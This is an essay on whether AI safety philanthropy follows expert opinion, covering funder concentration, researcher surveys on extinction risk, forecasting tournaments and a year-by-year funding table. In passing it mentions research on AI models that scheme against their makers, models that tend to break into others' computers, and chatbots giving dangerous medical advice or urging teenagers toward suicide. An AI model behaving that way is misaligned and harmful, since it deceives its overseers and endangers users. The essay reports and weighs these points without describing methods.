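Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, thinks talk of extinction serves AI companies. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), he compares them with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives respond by drawing attention to future catastrophes. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating a law about problems such as discrimination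 and deepfakes. Elon Musk and others then called for a pause in AI development, which none of them observed. Within months, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules.

The timing fits his account, but he has no direct evidence of a strategy. The EU's AI Act doesn't fit it very well either, because the version adopted in 2024 kept rules on discrimination and deepfakes and added duties for the makers of the most capable models. Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same warnings. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win restrictions that would hurt its competitors. A company might want strict rules for others and loose ones for itself, but neither author shows that the warnings are insincere.

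The best argument for working on present harms is that researchers can count cases, try a remedy and find out whether it works, whatever anyone's motives are. UnHerd mentions chatbots that give dangerous medical advice or persuade teenagers to kill themselves. Altman helped pay for a similar test of cash payments as a possible answer to job losses. The $60 million trial, described in Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), followed 3,000 people on lower incomes for three years. About a third received $1,000 a month and the rest $50. The larger payments gave people more freedom over work and housing but didn't solve problems such as chronic illness.

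However, proving that a harm exists doesn't show that a grant will reduce it. A donor who cares most about measured results may buy bed nets instead, because nobody appears to have published a comparable cost per case of discrimination or suicide prevented. Some grants help with both kinds of harm. For example, outside testing before a model's release can find bad medical advice as well as a tendency to break into other people's computers.

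### Foundations that chose differently

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The average of $100 million a year is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave for AI risk in 2025. The coalition's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The foundations' main reason was that people should have a say in how AI changes their lives, and a handful of companies shouldn't make those decisions alone.

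AI researchers can't confirm or refute that reason, because it is about who should have power. It also changes whom a funder should consult. A foundation that wants to know how software is affecting schools or warehouses needs to ask teachers and warehouse workers as well as academics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, criticises AI companies for designing their safety frameworks internally, without "democratic deliberation or community consultation". People who have been harmed can tell a funder what went wrong and whether a remedy would be acceptable to them. They may not know which organisation can deliver it, so the funder still has to judge the grantee.

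Circularity affects these foundations too. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is one of the best-known critics of AI safety, and *Whose Safety?* relies on her work with the philosopher Émile Torres. When she started a research institute in 2021, its early funders included Ford, MacArthur and the Kapor Center, whose sister foundation is also in the coalition. She already held her opinion, so there is no need to suppose that they bought it. But if they cite her institute as evidence that present harms deserve priority, they are relying on experts they fund, much as safety donors do.

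AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom check each other's work. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that they mostly collaborate within their own field and that the few links between the fields are fragile. A donor who consults only one group will therefore hear little about the other's best work.

### When one funder supports most of a field

Coefficient Giving provided about four-fifths of the money that large private funders gave for AI risk in 2025, and its share is forecast to fall to about three-fifths in 2026. Both shares are rough, since Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns of some double counting. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants.

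A group that gets most of its money from one funder may have no other source to turn to if a single programme officer loses interest. Some groups plan with this in mind, asking in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving will think. Such dependence can distort expert advice even without pressure from the funder, because a researcher has little to gain by telling the field's main donor that its favourite approach won't work. Criticism is still possible. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published a long article on how insular the field is and disclosed the funding. But criticising a whole field is easier than telling the donor that a particular grant was a mistake.

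Under one proposal, the new AI donors would build a few separate funders of similar size instead of giving through Coefficient Giving. If each of two funders had an independent 10% chance of dropping a grantee in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 1%. But if both held mostly AI shares, a crash could hurt both at once, and the chance of losing both might stay close to 10%. New funders would also do little to widen the range of opinion if they all hired from the same circle.

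There can also be too many funders. If each has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so is about 14% with three funders and 40% with ten. Having a few large funders who discuss possible harms with each other seems a sensible compromise. To support groups that test AI companies, donors could go further and pay into a common fund, whose managers would own no AI shares and would decide which groups get the money.

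### Signs that an endorsement is independent

A donor can start by asking whether the expert has received or hopes to receive money from the field's main funders, or holds shares in an AI company. An expert without these ties may know less about the work, so the donor might ask an outsider to judge the methods and an insider to explain why the question matters. Open Philanthropy did roughly this with MIRI in 2016.

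An expert's endorsement is often better evidence when it goes against their own interest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity vested, and his warning about extinction reached over 100 million people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the warning turned an esoteric debate into a question for lawmakers and investors. Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build very general AI, replied in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic. Giving up the equity is good evidence that Coxon means what he says. But if he already believed it when he was hired, his resignation is weaker evidence that something he saw at Anthropic would alarm a neutral observer. Hinton's warning carries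 more weight in this respect, because he changed his mind after decades of building the technology.

Employees' silence is also hard to interpret. TheZvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that companies that wanted to spread fear as marketing wouldn't discourage their staff from talking about the risk. This is a good reply to Kayser-Bril. But that discouragement also means that interviews with former employees over-represent people who were worried enough to leave.

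Evidence against interest can also count against a project. Google DeepMind recently pulled back from some of its own work on mechanistic interpretability. A donor considering a grant in that field should give this more weight than Hendrycks's criticism, because DeepMind had invested in the approach.

The third sign is that an endorsement has survived a determined attempt to refute it. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on AI models that scheme against their makers with ape language research 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but after studying the videotapes closely, he concluded in 1979 that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers. His conclusion was hard to dismiss because he had wanted the opposite result.

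Something similar is possible for AI risk, though it may not produce agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had 22 sceptical and worried forecasters examine each other's arguments at length. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An opponent might make more progress on narrower questions. Before renewing a large grant, a funder could have someone outside the organisation choose a known critic of the approach, pay that critic to examine the results, and promise in advance to publish the findings.

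## Did the money follow the experts?

If donors insist on expert endorsement before funding work on AI risk, most of the money should arrive after experts endorse the work, and work that no expert has endorsed should stay small. If donors trust their own judgement, some large grants should come before the endorsements. If donors act without experts but give more once experts agree with them, giving should rise soon after each major warning.

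The comparison works best for the claim that AI is dangerous, because surveys and open letters on that question have dates.

### How dangerous experts think AI is

AI Impacts ran its large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 people took part in the 2023 round, about 15% of those invited. Most answered one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

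| Cause the question named | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. On the general question about future advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so no single figure represents what researchers think.

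The answers are also inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one way AI could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate was twice as high in the group asked about loss of control. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that a specific scenario made the danger easier to imagine.

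Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates saw example odds of other unlikely events. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that it is a serious possibility. The surveys' leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have misunderstood the method and underrate it. Even so, a donor shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10%.

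Public warnings multiplied in 2023, but the researchers AI Impacts surveyed didn't become more worried. The median answers to the extinction questions repeated from 2022 stayed the same. On a broader question about the long-run effects of very advanced AI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can double when a few respondents in a hundred move from 5% to 10%.

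Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited to the 2024 survey responded. Across the three extinction questions, 51% of the answers gave a probability of 10% or higher. If nobody who didn't respond would have given such an answer, the share among everyone invited would be about 5%. This assumption is extreme, but the survey can't rule it out. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list of invitees.

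Experts can believe a danger is real without thinking it should come first. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But the survey's definition of safety research included policy research on AI's benefits and work to make models easier to interpret, so that figure is weaker support for work on extinction than it looks.

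### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were specialists in a relevant field or superforecasters, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to the blog post *The extinction tournament*, the plan was that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups towards the same answers. The groups didn't converge on most of the risks they considered.

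You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondhand summary, puts the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3.9% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. AI safety work is therefore worth about ten times as much to a donor who accepts the specialists' estimate. To match bed nets that save a life for every $5,000, $1 billion of that work would have to cut the risk by about one part in 1,560 if the specialists are right, or one part in 150 if the superforecasters are. Both might be achievable, so a donor could accept the lower estimate and still fund the field.

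The groups' records so far don't show which group to believe. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. Berger's remark that specialists have lately beaten superforecasters was only about the speed of AI progress. A good record on either kind of question would be weak evidence that a group is right about extinction in 2100.

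### What a signature or a warning adds

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that over 350 experts and public figures signed it. The statement doesn't estimate the probability of extinction, recommend an approach to reducing the risk or propose a budget. Like any open letter, it also can't show what share of experts agreed with it.

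Berger and Oehlsen point out in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that three signatories, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, have shifted their work towards AI safety. Changing the focus of one's work is stronger evidence of sincere concern than signing a statement, because it demands more of the researcher.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled machine learning researchers knew little about basic safety concepts, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. The arguments for AI risk may have persuaded the people who studied them, or people who were already worried may have been more willing to study them. To tell which, a donor would need to know what the same researchers thought before and after reading the arguments.

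More recent warnings are harder to compare with the surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But the study's definition of a catastrophe includes losses of just over $100 billion. By the estimate Shulman and Thornley use, COVID-19 cost the United States about 160 times as much without threatening human survival.

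In September 2026, researchers close to the leading companies gave blunter warnings. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Both men have worked on the problem for years, so their warnings are better evidence of how urgent insiders think it is than of whether a newcomer would be convinced.

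### When experts expect advanced AI

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is different from an estimate of how dangerous it will be. A researcher might expect it in 2030 and think it will be safe, or expect it in 2080 and think it will kill everyone. Still, an early arrival would leave donors less time to prepare.

Expert forecasts of the arrival date have moved much more than their estimates of the danger. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. These are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave this a 50% chance:

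| Survey | Year |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Wording affects these answers too. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines could do every task better than people, the date was 2047. When it asked when they could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. It isn't clear how the first could happen 69 years before the second. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

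The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which mostly covers the speed and effects of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century". In spring 2026, the median forecast for when AI would outperform top professionals in nearly all desk work was 2050, assuming this happens this century. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. A funder that plans for transformative AI within a few years therefore sides with a minority of experts on timing, though that minority may be better informed.

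### The money, year by year

No single source covers AI safety funding from 2014 to 2026, so the table joins several counts that measure different things.

| Year | Money | What the figure covers | Main endorsements and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the whole field | Russell describes the value alignment problem |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same | Open letter after the Puerto Rico conference |
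| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same | First AI Impacts survey |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Same, forecast in February | First survey's results become widely known |
| 2018 | No comparable total | – | – |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist funders | – |
| 2020 | No comparable total | – | Ord's *The Precipice* |
| 2021 | No comparable total | – | – |
| 2022 | about $32 million | FTX Future Fund only, February to August | Second AI Impacts survey; forecasting tournament |
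| 2023 | about $76 million | Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund | Pause letter; extinction statement; third survey |
| 2024 | about $77 million | Same | Interim International AI Safety Report |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's own count | Same |
| 2025 | $351 million | Same | First full International AI Safety Report |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | Same | Warnings by company researchers; fourth survey published |

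The figures for 2014 to 2017 come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which counts organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from very advanced AI. They leave out related work in ordinary computer science but include company research teams, which accounted for about a quarter of the 2016 total, so philanthropists paid for less than the table suggests. The 2017 figure is a forecast made a month before Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which would add about $10 million a year. Yet *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which also supplies the 2019 figure, puts the 2017 total at only about $9 million.

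The 2023 figure and the lower one for 2024 each combine funding from the two largest funders in the same overview. The overview's 2024 total for all identified funders was $111.2 million. This total isn't purely philanthropic, because it includes about $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and a similar amount from OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving's numbers from 2024 onwards cover technical research, security and programmes that bring people into the field. Its giving for 2024 comes to $46 million for technical research, $63.6 million in the outside overview, or $168 million on its own broader count. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is more than three times the outside figure for 2023, but most of the increase comes from the change in definition.

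The sources also date the money differently. AI Impacts tried to count money when organisations spent it. The Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in 2015, but none of that money appears in the 2015 total, and 37% of it appears in 2016. Coefficient Giving counts commitments, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The early figures therefore record grants some time after donors decided to make them, while the recent figures include money for work that has yet to be done.

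### Donors who gave first

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn funded AI risk work before academics endorsed it, so some donors will give without expert support. But the amounts were small. In 2014, after more than a decade of warnings from MIRI and its supporters, AI Impacts found only two organisations doing nearly all the work, with $1.75 million between them. This fits the prediction that work without expert endorsement stays small, but it also fits the simpler explanation that very few rich people had heard of the problem.

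Thiel's later behaviour is odd for a donor who cares about endorsement. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, he appears to have last given to the field in 2015, the same year many AI researchers signed the open letter. His reasons may have had nothing to do with experts.

The increases after the 2015 letter fit the theory better, though not perfectly. Musk's $10 million gift in response to the letter led to many small technical projects in 2016, and the number of organisations with AI safety programmes rose from two to more than 50. But AI Impacts attributes most of the growth in 2015 to MIRI and to the first company researchers. Academics had been ignoring MIRI, and the signatories hadn't endorsed its approach.

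Whether Open Philanthropy followed the experts depends on which endorsement counts. It waited for the Puerto Rico conference before giving, by which time Karnofsky had changed his mind about silent experts. If the 2015 letter is sufficient, the experts came first. But the letter was vague about extinction, and the explicit statement came eight years later, after Open Philanthropy had already spent a great deal. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts its AI safety giving since 2017 at about $336 million. Even if that total includes 2023 and 2024, about $226 million of it came before 2023.

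Donors also funded particular approaches and grantees before experts had approved them. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2016 although most reviewers were unimpressed, and it funded OpenAI in 2017 without any published outside review. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million in roughly six months. Donors who required an expert endorsement like the 2023 statement could not have made these grants.

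Some early donations seem to have depended more on donors' wealth than on expert opinion. In 2017, MIRI received several gifts from people who had become rich when cryptocurrency prices rose sharply. Academic opinion of MIRI hadn't changed much that year, but its supporters had more money to give.

### What happened after the 2023 statement

Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund together gave almost exactly the same amount to AI safety in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the statement on extinction had no large immediate effect on philanthropists. On the outside count, Open Philanthropy's giving rose from $46 million to $63.6 million, while the amount from Tallinn's fund fell from about $30 million to $13.2 million. Part of the 2023 money may have been a response to the statement, which appeared in May of that year, but any such response didn't lead to further growth in 2024.

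Companies moved sooner. In October 2023 an industry group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced a $10 million fund for safety testing, and in December OpenAI announced another $10 million for outside researchers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly endorsed a statement that the risk should be a global priority. The funds therefore show that some of the statement's supporters would put money towards the problem, but not that it persuaded anybody else. $10 million was also a small sum for companies of that size.

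Governments mostly acted later than philanthropists. Britain's £100 million came just before the statement, and the taskforce's safety mission just after it. But the public had also just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and governments in several countries were already discussing regulation. So much happened within a few months that the order of events is weak evidence of which mattered most.

The large increase in philanthropy came in 2025, when Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled, and 2026, when they are on course to nearly triple. This could be a delayed response to the 2023 statement, since a funder has to hire staff and grantees have to write plans. But other things had also changed by then, and Coefficient Giving has said which of them it considers important.

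### Other reasons for the increase

Coefficient Giving cites experts when it explains why it is giving more. It says many of them now think transformative AI could arrive sooner than they had expected, possibly within a few years. It cites them for an earlier date rather than a higher estimate of the danger, which fits the surveys. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI moved 14 years earlier, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction didn't change between 2022 and 2023.

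The head of its AI and biosecurity grants adds that her own expected dates have moved earlier. She mentions the rapid improvement of AI models, their growing ability to write software, the revenue of the leading companies and her daily use of AI. She can observe most of these without deferring to anybody.

Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, describes a similar change in his own views. He initially doubted that AI risk was as important, or as possible to reduce, as his colleagues believed. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't, and he now treats continued rapid progress as the default. He cites Epoch's index of AI capabilities and METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete among his evidence. Specialists produced both, so he relies on experts to measure AI but draws his own conclusion from their findings.

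The same evidence may have influenced experts and donors separately. Suppose a new model is the first to write good software. A professor who uses it might become worried enough to sign a letter, and a donor who uses it might double a budget. If the letter comes out before the new budget, the donor will seem to have followed the professor, even though both were reacting to the model.

Another explanation for the growth in AI safety funding is that donors have more money to give. Coefficient Giving wants AI safety groups to be ready for the new donors it expects. It has also increased its giving for global health and farm animals this year, which surveys about extinction from AI can't explain.

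Greater wealth can't explain all of the growth in AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by a little over 50% in 2025. If its AI safety funding had grown by 50%, it would have reached about $252 million. It reached $351 million, so the organisation also gave AI safety a larger share of the total.

Biosecurity is a useful comparison because the same person oversees both programmes. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, growing slightly faster than AI safety did that year, and have passed $150 million so far in 2026. Part of the reason may be that AI could help people design biological weapons. But the similar growth also suggests that faster decisions, larger grants and more staff raised both budgets, regardless of what experts were saying about either danger.

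Grantmaking capacity probably explains much of the delay after 2023. Berger admits that the technical AI safety team started slowly in 2024. In early 2025 the team invited proposals on a detailed list of research topics and simplified its approval process, and it made more than 200 grants that year. Berger also says that more capable models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments. Before that, the field lacked promising lines of research, which more signatures could not have provided.

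### What the dates can show about cause

Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars before experts broadly and explicitly endorsed concern about extinction risk, so they didn't require such an endorsement, and some didn't require any academic endorsement. The 2023 statement also doesn't seem to have quickly increased philanthropic giving, because the two largest funders together gave no more in 2024 than in 2023.

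It is much harder to show that endorsement had no effect. Experts have published a new warning, survey or report about AI risk in most years since 2014, so almost any increase in giving will have followed one fairly closely, even if the donors never read it. Coefficient Giving also provides such a large share of the money that the totals mostly reflect its decisions.

Money can also come before an endorsement and help produce it. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in general support in April 2023, a month before the center published the statement on extinction. There is no sign that the grant bought anyone's signature, but it helped fund the organisation that collected the signatures.

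The AI Impacts survey from December 2024 is a small natural test, because its higher median became public only in September 2026. Coefficient Giving doubled its AI commitments in 2025 and committed another $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Unless its staff saw the results early, the new median can't have caused either increase. The staff could still have been responding to the same researchers' views, heard in conversation.

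Before AI Impacts publishes its next survey, Coefficient Giving could write down what it would spend on AI safety if the median estimate of extinction risk were 1%, 10% or 30%. That would make the survey a much better test of whether funding follows expert opinion. If the three budgets were nearly the same, outsiders would know that the funder wasn't relying on the survey, whatever it later said about experts.
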